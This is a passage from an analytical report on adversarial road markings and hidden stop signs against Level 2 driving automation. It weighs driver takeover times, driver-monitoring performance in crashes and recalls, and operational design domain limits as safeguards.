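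Sato and colleagues tested whether the look of their patch would make drivers suspicious. Through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they recruited 100 people with driving experience, 79 of whom had used lane centring. Participants imagined that lane centring was on and looked at images of the view from the driver's seat at 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the car would leave its lane. The last image showed the view just before the patch began to take effect. For each image, participants said whether they would take over.

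With the most visible of three patches, fewer than 20 per cent would have taken over at 2.5 seconds or earlier, and fewer than 25 per cent at one second. With the two fainter patches, fewer than 15 per cent would have taken over at 2.5 seconds or earlier, about the same as for a repair patch with no pattern.

The researchers accepted only people who would have left the system on when the road had no patch, so the sample lacks the most cautious drivers. They think real drivers would take over less often than these figures suggest, because a patch on a highway is farther away and harder to see, and because a digitally inserted patch looks less natural than a printed one. The look of the road gives little warning, so most drivers would start to react only once the car began to swerve.

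None of these surveys can show whether people would notice that swerve. Participants look at a still image with a question that prompts them to find something wrong, while drivers divide their attention between mirrors, traffic and the road ahead. Participants also can't feel the wheel turn or the car lean. The surveys therefore probably overstate how often drivers would notice a marking and understate how often they would notice a car going the wrong way.

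Drivers' promises to take over also deserve some scepticism. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a Macquarie University study in which people using automated driving overestimated their awareness and readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving manually.

### Takeover time, with and without a warning

To correct an error, a driver has to perceive it, work out what is happening, choose a response, get hands and feet into position and act. *Takeover time* covers all of this, from the failure or the car's request to an effective correction. Most experiments stop timing at the first press of the brake or turn of the wheel, so their figures are somewhat low.

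*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Level 2 conditions averaged 2.14 seconds and higher levels 2.80. Only five of the experiments used a real car. The researchers excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel, as Autopilot does, so the 2.14-second average applies to people supervising with their hands off the wheel.

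Several of their comparisons, each between conditions within the same experiment, bear on adversarial markings. Drivers took control an average of 0.58 seconds sooner when the car asked them to than when it did not. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over than the first, and for nearly every driver an adversarial marking would be the first. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a later review of 100 articles, treats this variation as a central difficulty in deciding how much time a car should allow for a takeover.

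The newer meta-analysis, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time*, covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3 and associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 per cent shorter takeover time. If the alert alone caused that difference, a takeover that took 2.5 seconds with an alert would take about 7 without one, which is hard to reconcile with a gain of 0.58 seconds. The 64.7 per cent figure comes from a regression across studies that differ in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence of the alert's own effect.

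But 0.58 seconds probably understates the time drivers lose in a silent failure. Experiments without a request usually measure response time from an event the driver can see, such as a stopped car ahead. When lane centring fails silently, there may be nothing to see until the car has started to drift.

Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested this case in *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, and those with their hands off after 8.5 seconds. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary. This is the best experimental support for Tesla's claim, and also for requiring hands on the wheel.

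The drift must have been gentle, however, if people who took nearly four seconds could still act before reaching the line. Drivers respond sooner when the need to steer is obvious and urgent. In laboratory studies of such cases, they reacted to silent failures within one to two seconds, though their steering took longer to settle. Even with much more time, some drivers respond too slowly. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study of Autopilot in which 40 per cent of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working.

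Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations produce both fast reactions and crashes, so the fast reactions may not have caused the crashes. Even so, how soon a driver first turns the wheel is a poor measure of whether they have corrected the error.

### The time budget on a dirty road patch

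The table compares drivers' reaction times with the 0.9 seconds that Sato and colleagues' patch typically took to push a car out of its lane, and converts each time into distance.

| Event | Time | Distance at 45 mph | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch has moved the car out of its lane (Sato and colleagues) | 0.9 s | 18 m | 26 m |
| Average Level 2 takeover (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues) | 2.14 s | 43 m | 62 m |
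| Driver reaction that the patch study assumed (Sato and colleagues) | 2.5 s | 50 m | 73 m |
| First steering input, hands on the wheel (Hussain and colleagues) | 3.7 s | 74 m | 108 m |
| First steering input, hands off the wheel (Hussain and colleagues) | 8.5 s | 171 m | 247 m |

On these figures, a driver at 65 mph who needs 2.5 seconds reacts 47 metres after the car has left its lane.

The 2.5 seconds is an assumption, though, and it may not fit this case. Sato and colleagues took it from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to recognise a hazard after the eyes see it and 0.75 to 1 second to act. British guidance and the US National Safety Council both use three seconds. *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of patch, assumed 2.3 seconds.

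These are all reaction times for braking at something the driver sees. Sato and colleagues argue that they apply to steering too, because a driver who has handed over the steering is as passive about it as an ordinary driver is about braking. They also think 2.5 seconds is a generous estimate of how quickly a driver would react, since people come to rely on automation.

That argument is stronger for a driver with hands in their lap than for one holding the wheel. A driver holding the wheel feels it turn and doesn't have to see and recognise a hazard first. In Autopilot, a firm enough grip might end the attack by itself, because steering input switches off lane centring. A hands-on driver could plausibly react to a sudden, strong pull in much less than 2.5 seconds.

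Even so, 0.9 seconds is very little time to react. The shortest of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected was 0.69 seconds. They also describe an experiment in which people had to brake as soon as a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. Those people took 0.87 seconds, even though they knew what to watch for. After the driver reacts, the car also needs time to respond to the steering. Even if holding the wheel halved the assumed reaction time to 1.25 seconds, a typical patch would still succeed before the driver reacted.

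At lower speeds, the quickest drivers could react before the car leaves its lane. In the earlier paper's three test scenes, the car took 0.9 seconds to leave a highway lane at 78 mph, 1.0 second at 65 mph and 1.3 seconds at 45 mph. A driver who reacted in 1.25 seconds would do so just before the car left the lane at 45 mph, with no time left for the steering to take effect.

The best remaining argument for the driver as a safeguard is that leaving the lane is not yet a crash. A driver who reacts late can still steer back, but only if the next lane is empty and there is no barrier, because the car keeps moving sideways in the meantime. In the 65 mph scene it drifted 0.745 metres in one second. If its sideways speed rose steadily, it was moving sideways at about 1.5 metres per second when it reached the line. At that speed it would be about 3 metres from its starting position after 2.5 seconds,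 which is most of the width of a US highway lane.

### A stop sign that the driver can still read

A stop sign hidden from the vehicle's perception gives the driver far more time to respond, because an attentive driver can read it from well back and obey it without steering feel or quick reflexes. The attack would fail if the driver took responsibility for stopping at every stop sign and kept a foot ready to brake.

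A driver who has watched the car stop at a hundred signs expects it to stop at the next one, and so notices the fault only when the car fails to brake. Suppose the car normally slows for a stop sign at 3 metres per second squared. From 35 mph, it would have to start braking 41 metres before the line. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds from that point to realise that the car isn't braking and to brake, the car will have travelled 39 of those 41 metres. If the driver takes only one second, 25 metres remain, and the car can stop by slowing at nearly 5 metres per second squared, which is hard braking but possible on a dry road.

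A test-track experiment shows how strong the expectation can be. Drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes, until the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explicitly told some drivers what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

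In the formula for uncorrected errors, this would lower $c$, the share corrected in time, from 0.9 to at most 0.72, and raise the number of uncorrected errors in the earlier example from 10 to at least 28. An object that appears suddenly is a harder test than a stop sign in plain view, so the share corrected for hidden signs may well be higher.

Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) found in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* that requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not prevent late responses or crashes in such a conflict. This seems to contradict Hussain and colleagues, whose hands-on drivers reacted 4.8 seconds sooner than the others. One possible explanation is that drivers holding the wheel can feel lane centring drift, but feel nothing through the wheel when the car fails to brake. If so, a hands-on requirement would help against slower lane attacks but hardly at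 all against hidden signs.

When a car brakes for a false sign, the driver has to make the opposite correction and press the accelerator. In a simulator study, 25 of 32 drivers could not override emergency braking that had no cause. Emergency braking is harsher than a planned stop at a sign, so drivers may do better when a car slows for a false sign. Still, they might instinctively let the car brake, and the drivers behind cannot prevent that.

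### Showing the driver what the car has detected

Some people wanted the car to point out the stop sign, and researchers have since tested displays that show drivers what the car has detected. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator with a simulated windscreen display. All were used to driver assistance or owned a car with it. Each met six silent failures, in which the system missed a hazard such as a pedestrian or roadworks and gave no warning. One group had no extra display. A second saw boxes around everything the system had detected, so they could see that it had missed a pedestrian who had no box. A third saw the path the car planned to follow, and a fourth saw both.

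Drivers failed to take over in about 14.5 per cent of the events, and did so more often at night and when something hid the hazard at first. The test conditions favoured the drivers, who were 27 on average, had practised on one silent failure beforehand and went through six in a single drive. A driver on the road might meet one in years. The simulator also counted any firm steering or braking as a success and then skipped ahead, so nobody had to complete the manoeuvre.

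Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation higher than drivers who had no display. Showing the planned path mainly raised drivers' trust in the system. Drivers who saw both trusted the car most, but rated their awareness lower than those who saw only the boxes. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, although drivers with better awareness took over more often. Wang, Yan and colleagues call these regressions exploratory, and with only 48 drivers split into four groups, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

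For altered signs, the equivalent of the boxes is the message and red line that Tesla's cars display when they detect a stop sign. A driver who looks for the line from 100 metres away learns that the car has missed the sign several seconds before it should begin to brake. But the driver has to glance at the screen at every junction, and will probably stop checking after always finding the line there. The planned path seems wrong to add for this purpose, since it made people trust a failing system more.

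## How driver monitoring performs in everyday driving

In most experiments on silent failures, the drivers were already watching the road, because the researchers had reminded them to or because the session was short and plainly a test. On an ordinary commute, only the car reminds them. The evidence from everyday driving comes from a month-long study of volunteers, surveys of owners, detailed US investigations of two crashes, and a recall of two million Teslas. None of it involves an adversarial marking, but it gives an idea of how likely a driver is to be watching when the software makes a mistake.

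### What the sensors measure

The older method measures torque, the turning force the driver's hands put on the steering wheel. When the sensor registers too little force for a set time, the car warns the driver. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how this worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then had no other way of checking attention. First a grey icon appeared on the central display, with a flashing blue light and an instruction to turn the wheel slightly. The driver could clear the warning by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or moving a dial on the wheel. If the driver did none of these, the car added louder and more urgent alerts. Finally, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

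Force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention. About half of the warnings in the IIHS study went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently weren't turning it enough. Drivers can also satisfy the sensor without watching the road, by nudging the wheel on cue or hanging a weight on it. The test kit in IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) includes a 5-pound ankle weight to strap to the wheel. Early versions could also stay on with little force detected. On the trip that ended in a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

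A driver-facing camera measures attention more directly, because it tracks the head and eyes. Ford puts one on the steering column of its Mustang Mach-E for BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that allows hands-free driving on certain mapped highways. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, a side window or the footwell, and only the windscreen counts as attentive.

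If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime sounds only if they keep looking there for three more seconds. A continuous sound and a vibration follow, and then the car brakes to about 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane lines. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the car also uses the torque sensor and first warns the driver after 15 seconds without force on the wheel.

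Neither sensor measures whether the driver is thinking about the road. The 21 test-track drivers who crashed while looking straight at the obstacle had their hands on the wheel, so both kinds of monitoring would probably have classed them as attentive.

### A month with the system

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent volunteers cars with Level 2 systems and recorded how their behaviour changed. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports the first study, in which 10 people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement while driving as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These are the corrected figures IIHS published after finding errors in how it had coded the video.

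A larger Volvo study followed 29 volunteers, each for four weeks. Volvo updated the lane centring and then the attention reminders during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. Every version required hands on the wheel. In all three groups, people ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups did so more in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had the updated reminders, did not become more distracted over the month, but it was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time from the beginning. The researchers had also changed how they recruited, so this group consisted of people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, could not say whether the updates made any difference.

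The Tesla study is the best evidence of how people respond to the warnings. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Model 3 for a month and covered a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot. They triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver caused 12 of the lockouts.

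Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and how little they had to do to clear the warning. In the ten seconds before and after each alert, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than they had at first, and they let go again sooner once the alert stopped. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing drivers' behaviour but need to be backed by better safeguards to produce attentive driving.

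A study of fourteen people and one car model can't give a reliable rate for drivers in general, and the volunteers were new to the system. Tesla has since added the cabin camera to its monitoring. The pattern is still a problem for any plan that relies on the driver to notice a hidden stop sign, because a lack of warnings may mean only that the driver has learned their timing.

Better automation may also make inattention worse. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with a newer system that steered for longer stretches than with an earlier one from the same maker. In a separate survey the NTSB cites, 12 to 52 per cent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving.

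### Two drivers whom the camera passed as attentive

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 75 mph with BlueCruise on hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a highway in San Antonio. Eight days later another Mach-E, doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia, hit the rearmost of two stationary cars. The drivers of all three stationary cars died. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

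These failures resemble a hiding attack, although nobody had altered anything on the roads. The car did not respond to something in its path and gave no warning, while a camera was supposed to make sure the driver responded. Part of the failure was by design. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for vehicles it has never detected moving, because the software can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars and brake unnecessarily.

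The San Antonio car recorded where its driver looked in the last five seconds. He looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He had been following navigation directions to a charging station. Each glance at the road, even the one of 0.2 seconds, reset the five-second timer, and the software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule, a driver could look at the road for 0.2 seconds in every five, about 4 per cent of the time, and never get a warning.

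He got two earlier warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that he was looking away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. So even the warning that worked as Ford intended drew his attention only briefly before he looked at the screen again.

In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact. A single image from two seconds before impact shows her upright with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same position in a similar car and look at a phone held there. The software classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera sits below the phone and can't distinguish looking at the phone from looking over it. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford's camera system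 is not designed to detect.

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. It asked Ford to change the monitoring in new cars so that it adds up short glances away, distinguishes looking at a phone in the line of sight from looking at the road, and times its alerts to minimize how long drivers look away. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*).

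Ford's broader defence, as Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, is that the system is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". The company cited more than half a billion miles of use and nine crashes in hands-free mode. But whether drivers do pay attention is in doubt, and the crash count may be too low. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. When Ford tested General Motors' Super Cruise for comparison before launching BlueCruise, 80 per cent of participants missed critical cues as the system disengaged.

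Both crashed cars ran the first version of BlueCruise. The current version is 1.4, and drivers passed a billion hands-free miles in the autumn of 2026, according to Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. NHTSA, the US regulator, began its own preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. That June, it asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025), which listed four frontal collisions, two of them fatal. No recall or closure is known as of December 2026.

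NTSB also criticized Ford for letting BlueCruise run without Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, and for letting drivers set that system as much as 20 mph above the limit. Tying speed more strictly to signs would probably have helped in Philadelphia. But it would also let a tampered speed sign affect the car's speed more directly, because Ford's system uses the camera's reading when the camera and the map disagree about the limit.

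### A recall that reached nearly every car

Tesla's Autopilot recall of December 2023 is a test of whether a maker can tighten monitoring in cars already on the road. The investigation behind it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Planned changes in the recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, included more prominent visual alerts, simpler switching on and off, additional checks away from controlled-access highways and when approaching traffic controls, and eventual suspension from Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

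The driver check near traffic controls is the most relevant to stop signs, but a hiding attack might disable it. If the car relies on its cameras rather than its map to detect the sign, stickers that hide the sign would also prevent the check.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, as remedied. It is much less clear whether the remedy made drivers more attentive. In April 2024, four months after the recall, NHTSA opened a review with *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which lists 20 crashes of updated cars. It also notes that part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in and that a driver could easily reverse it.

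Twenty crashes among two million cars cannot show whether the update helped without the miles driven before and after it. The regulator's own tests are better evidence. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that with the cabin camera covered, the regulator found no difference between updated and unmodified cars in when the warnings began. The result doesn't show how the updated system performs with the camera working, but it does mean a driver who covered the lens had about as long before a warning as they would have had without the update. Tesla had issued the recall despite never agreeing with the regulator's findings on its monitoring, Electrek (2024) noted.

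The review has no known outcome as of December 2026. A separate NHTSA investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The investigation is partly about whether the system warns drivers adequately.

### How soon a car has to complain

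IIHS began rating driver monitoring to encourage makers to improve it. *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (IIHS, March 2024) gives the results for 14 Level 2 systems. Engineers covered the camera lens, draped cheesecloth over the driver's face, had the driver look down, and put a phone-sized foam block in the driver's hands. Eleven systems rated poor, two marginal and one, Lexus Teammate, acceptable. None met every requirement for driver monitoring. Ford's came very close but did not detect that the driver's hands were full, and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class had no driver-facing camera.

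The ratings also set deadlines for responding to a disengaged driver. The car should warn the driver in two forms, such as sound and light, within 10 seconds, and add a third form or begin an emergency slowdown by 20 seconds. Seven systems gave no two-form warning within 15 seconds. IIHS also wants the car to start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and prevent the driver from restarting the automation on that drive. Only General Motors' Super Cruise did all three.

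The Tesla software in these tests predated the recall, and IIHS expected rapid improvement. IIHS is not known to have published a second full round, so the 2024 grades are a poor guide to a car bought in 2026. The San Antonio crash also exposed a gap in the tests. In the eye-tracking test, the driver looks at the centre of the steering wheel until the test ends. A system can catch one long glance like this and still miss a driver who looks up for a fifth of a second every few seconds.

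Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings, covers this case in its driver engagement protocol of October 2025. As NTSB summarises it, the protocol expects a warning once the driver has looked away for more than 3 seconds at a stretch, or for 10 seconds in total within any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. The system must also detect phone use, including a phone held at the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver was well over the limit for looking away, and the Philadelphia driver's phone was in one of the positions the system must detect. Carmakers can choose not to follow the protocol, but their cars then can't get a top rating.

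The EU has required a camera-based distraction warning in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The warning has to work when the driver is steering as well as under automation. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024 in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, makes driver monitoring a condition of approval for driver control assistance systems. China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems in September 2025 that includes driver monitoring. The United States has no driver monitoring standard. NTSB has pressed NHTSA for one since 2020, and NHTSA presented early results of its research in November 2025.

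Even the strictest of these thresholds is long compared with the time a lane attack takes. The table compares them with the time the dirty road patch needed to push a car out of its lane.

| Event | Time | Distance at 65 mph | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty road patch has moved the car out of its lane | 0.9 s | 26 m | Sato and colleagues |
| Euro NCAP limit for one long look away | 3 s | 87 m | NTSB |
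| First alert from Lexus Teammate in testing | 4 s | 116 m | IIHS |
| First alert from the BlueCruise camera | 5 s | 145 m | NTSB |
| IIHS limit for a two-form warning | 10 s | 291 m | IIHS |
| First alert from Ford's torque sensor | 15 s | 436 m | NTSB |

A driver who looks down just before the patch will be out of the lane before any of these systems sounds an alert. Shorter limits wouldn't solve this, since drivers have to check mirrors and instruments, and a one-second limit would trigger constant warnings. Monitoring can help only by making drivers look away less, so that fewer are looking down when they reach the patch.

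### Getting drivers to accept it

Drivers may turn off a monitoring system that alerts them too often, so it matters whether they accept it. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with a camera that monitors the driver whether or not any automation is on. Of these, 87 per cent said they kept it on for most or all of their drives, and 70 per cent would want it again. Among those who used it, 64 per cent agreed that it made them safer drivers. Only 4 per cent had turned it off in their settings, mostly because it gave too many alerts.

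*Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (IIHS, 2025) reports owners' opinions of themselves, and the survey did not measure glances or crashes. Nearly all users (97 per cent) had received at least one distraction alert in the previous month. Many of the alerts they called false came when they were using the navigation or the radio, or changing lanes without signalling, so the camera may often have been right. For altered signs, the most useful feature of Subaru's design is that it monitors ordinary driving. A system that monitors only during lane centring does nothing when a car's only automation is a speed limit shown on the dashboard.

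Another approach is to keep the driver involved in the steering. IIHS showed videos to 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles who regularly used partial automation. In one video, the car came up behind a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in another, the trailer weaved in and out of its lane. Owners whose systems allow small steering corrections were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel when passing the trailer touching the line, and 48 per cent less likely when passing the weaving one. Most owners in both groups believed their system allowed such corrections, so the difference probably comes from habit rather than knowledge.

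These were stated intentions, and Nissan and Tesla buyers may differ in other ways. If the effect is real, it would help most against a slow drift, as holding the wheel did in the silent-failure experiment.

### What crash records show

Crash records might show whether supervised automation is safer than a driver alone. IIHS (2024) describes two comparisons, one by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), and one by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS. HLDI used insurance claims and found that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. For BMW and Mini vehicles from 2013 to 2017, crash avoidance features cut such claims by 13 per cent and adaptive cruise control was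 associated with a larger cut of 25 per cent, but the Level 2 system brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many parking-speed collisions that partial automation could not prevent, so Cicchino looked at police-reported front-to-rear and lane departure crashes of the same models in 17 states. ProPILOT Assist at first appeared to help. Rogues with ProPILOT and the other crash avoidance features had 62 per cent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance, while Rogues with only the other features had 54 per cent fewer.

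The advantage was just as large on slower roads, though, where people seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The advantage was also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better headlights. Cars with the system were probably safer for reasons unrelated to it.

Neither comparison could show whether the automation was on at the moment of a crash, and the cars are now old. The comparisons also didn't test monitoring, because they didn't compare the same system with and without it. They do weaken the assumption that a monitored driver using a Level 2 system is safer than the driver alone. An owner who turns off lane centring because of altered markings therefore loses a convenience, but no safety benefit that has been shown for these cars.

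### How much monitoring can add against a marking

Monitoring affects the share of errors corrected in time, $c$, and it does so only through the driver. Split $c$ into two parts: $a$, the chance that the driver is watching when the error comes, and $k$, the chance that a watching driver corrects it in time. Ignoring the few errors that an inattentive driver happens to catch,

$$c = a \times k.$$

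Monitoring can raise $a$, the chance that the driver is watching the road. It barely changes $k$, the chance that a watching driver corrects the error in time, because it does not detect the altered marking or give a watching driver more time. Suppose better monitoring raises $a$ from 0.7 to 0.9. For a hidden stop sign, with $k$ at an invented 0.8, the share of errors corrected rises from 0.56 to 0.72, and uncorrected errors fall by 36 per cent. For a dirty road patch that acts too quickly for nearly any driver to correct, with $k$ at 0.05, uncorrected errors fall by about 1 per cent.

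The 0.7 is roughly consistent with the third Volvo group, although drivers eating a sandwich don't always look away from the road. The gain to 0.9 is a guess and probably too high. Drivers who learn to look up just long enough to silence the alert raise the figure that the camera records, but a 0.2-second glance is probably too short for them to realize that the car has missed a sign.

For a robotaxi, $a$ is zero because there is no driver to monitor. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so monitoring can establish only that the driver is awake and able to respond, which does not help if the car never issues a takeover request.

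Supporters of monitoring have a good reply to all this. Most of what is wrong with it is fixable, and much of it by software. In every category that IIHS tested, at least one system already did well, and the Tesla recall showed that an update can reach nearly every car within about a year. Changing the reset from 0.2 seconds to 2 is a small piece of code next to making a perception model robust. (Software can't put a camera into a car that was built without one.)

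The stronger argument for tightening driver monitoring is based mainly on ordinary hazards rather than altered markings. The two BlueCruise crashes killed three people on unaltered roads, and stationary cars at night are a far more common hazard than altered stop signs. A maker that tightens monitoring to address such hazards also gets some protection against hidden signs at no extra cost, but almost none against a patch that acts in under a second.

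## What limits on where and when automation runs can achieve

A tighter operational design domain (ODD) switches the automation off on some roads, at some speeds or in some weather. Unlike driver monitoring, which leaves the automation running and tries to make sure that somebody is watching it, a tighter ODD can protect people even when the driver is distracted or, in a robotaxi, when there is no driver. It works only if the vehicle, or the company that runs it, can tell when these limits apply.

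### How makers write and enforce an ODD

In practice, an ODD is a list of conditions, and the maker needs a way to check each one and a response for when it no longer holds. The table shows three conditions for the hands-free mode of Ford's BlueCruise, in the version that NTSB examined after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

| Condition | How the car checks it | What happens when it fails |
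|---|---|---|
| Approved highway with entrance and exit ramps | Satellite positioning and a detailed map | Only the hands-on mode is available |
| Speed of 80 mph or less | The car's own speed | The car switches to the hands-on mode, which works up to 113 mph |
| Visible lane lines on both sides | The front camera | Neither mode can run |

Ford also approves only highways whose lane widths and curves fall within set limits. Roadworks are not on the list. Hands-free driving typically ends where a lane closes or narrows, but a reduced speed limit does not affect it unless the driver has also turned on the system that follows posted limits.

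When a condition for running automation is no longer met, the right response depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 function can hand the driving back at once. A Level 3 system must give the driver notice and keep driving until the driver takes over. A Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop, or avoid setting out on a route where it would have to stop.

Carmakers state some limits that their cars do not enforce. Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on approved highways, but its hands-on mode works on most roads with suitable lane lines, and Ford leaves the driver to judge whether the road is suitable. The NTSB praised the highway restriction because it does not depend on drivers following instructions, and warned that the hands-on mode could run on roads that are too demanding for it. In 2017, after the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to stop Level 2 systems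 from running in conditions they were not designed for. In 2026 it still found large differences between makers.

Manuals can also omit limits that exist in the software. Ford's owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it doesn't mention that above 65 mph the car won't slow for stationary vehicles, so even a careful reader might expect it to brake.

In the United States, makers choose whether to enforce the operational design domain (ODD) of a Level 2 system. The federal policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. congress.wiki's *Stay in Your Lane Act* summarises a Senate bill that would require makers to define an ODD, file it with NHTSA, publish it, and keep their systems inside it. techyes' *Level 2 operational design domain markey bill* quotes a briefing from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Ed Markey, which points out that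 Super Cruise and BlueCruise already keep to pre-mapped roads. Under the bill, makers would still write the definition, and a broad ODD that ignores altered markings might satisfy the law.

California regulates driverless cars more closely, by making the ODD a term of the permit. The state approved a larger ODD for Waymo on 21 November 2025, according to the company's *Advice Letter 0004*. Until then, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's Northern California area was limited to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. Waymo also needed the state utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan, and expanding its service took until August 2026. Since April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has also been able to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, according to California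 DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

### Keeping automation away from altered markings

In the formula for uncorrected errors, an ODD restriction lowers $N$, the number of cars that pass a marking with the vulnerable function on. Confining a function to highways with ramps brings $N$ close to zero for hidden stop signs, because those roads have no stop signs along them. The restriction does not protect against road patches. The patch that Sato and colleagues designed also works on highways, where BlueCruise's hands-free mode runs.

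For functions that do run on ordinary streets, a maker could use the map to switch off automatic stopping at every junction with a stop sign and leave the stopping to the driver. Drivers don't learn to rely on a car to stop for signs if it never does so by itself. The approach would fail if the function handled some stop signs and not others, since drivers would have to remember which.

A company can also exclude one road where somebody has reported a marking. In the earlier example, 200 cars a day passed a marking for ten days and 10 errors went uncorrected. Suppose 40 of the 200 cars belong to one robotaxi company, which learns of the marking after three days and closes the road to its fleet. If its cars have the same error and correction rates as the others, the closure prevents

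$$40 \times 7 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 1.4$$

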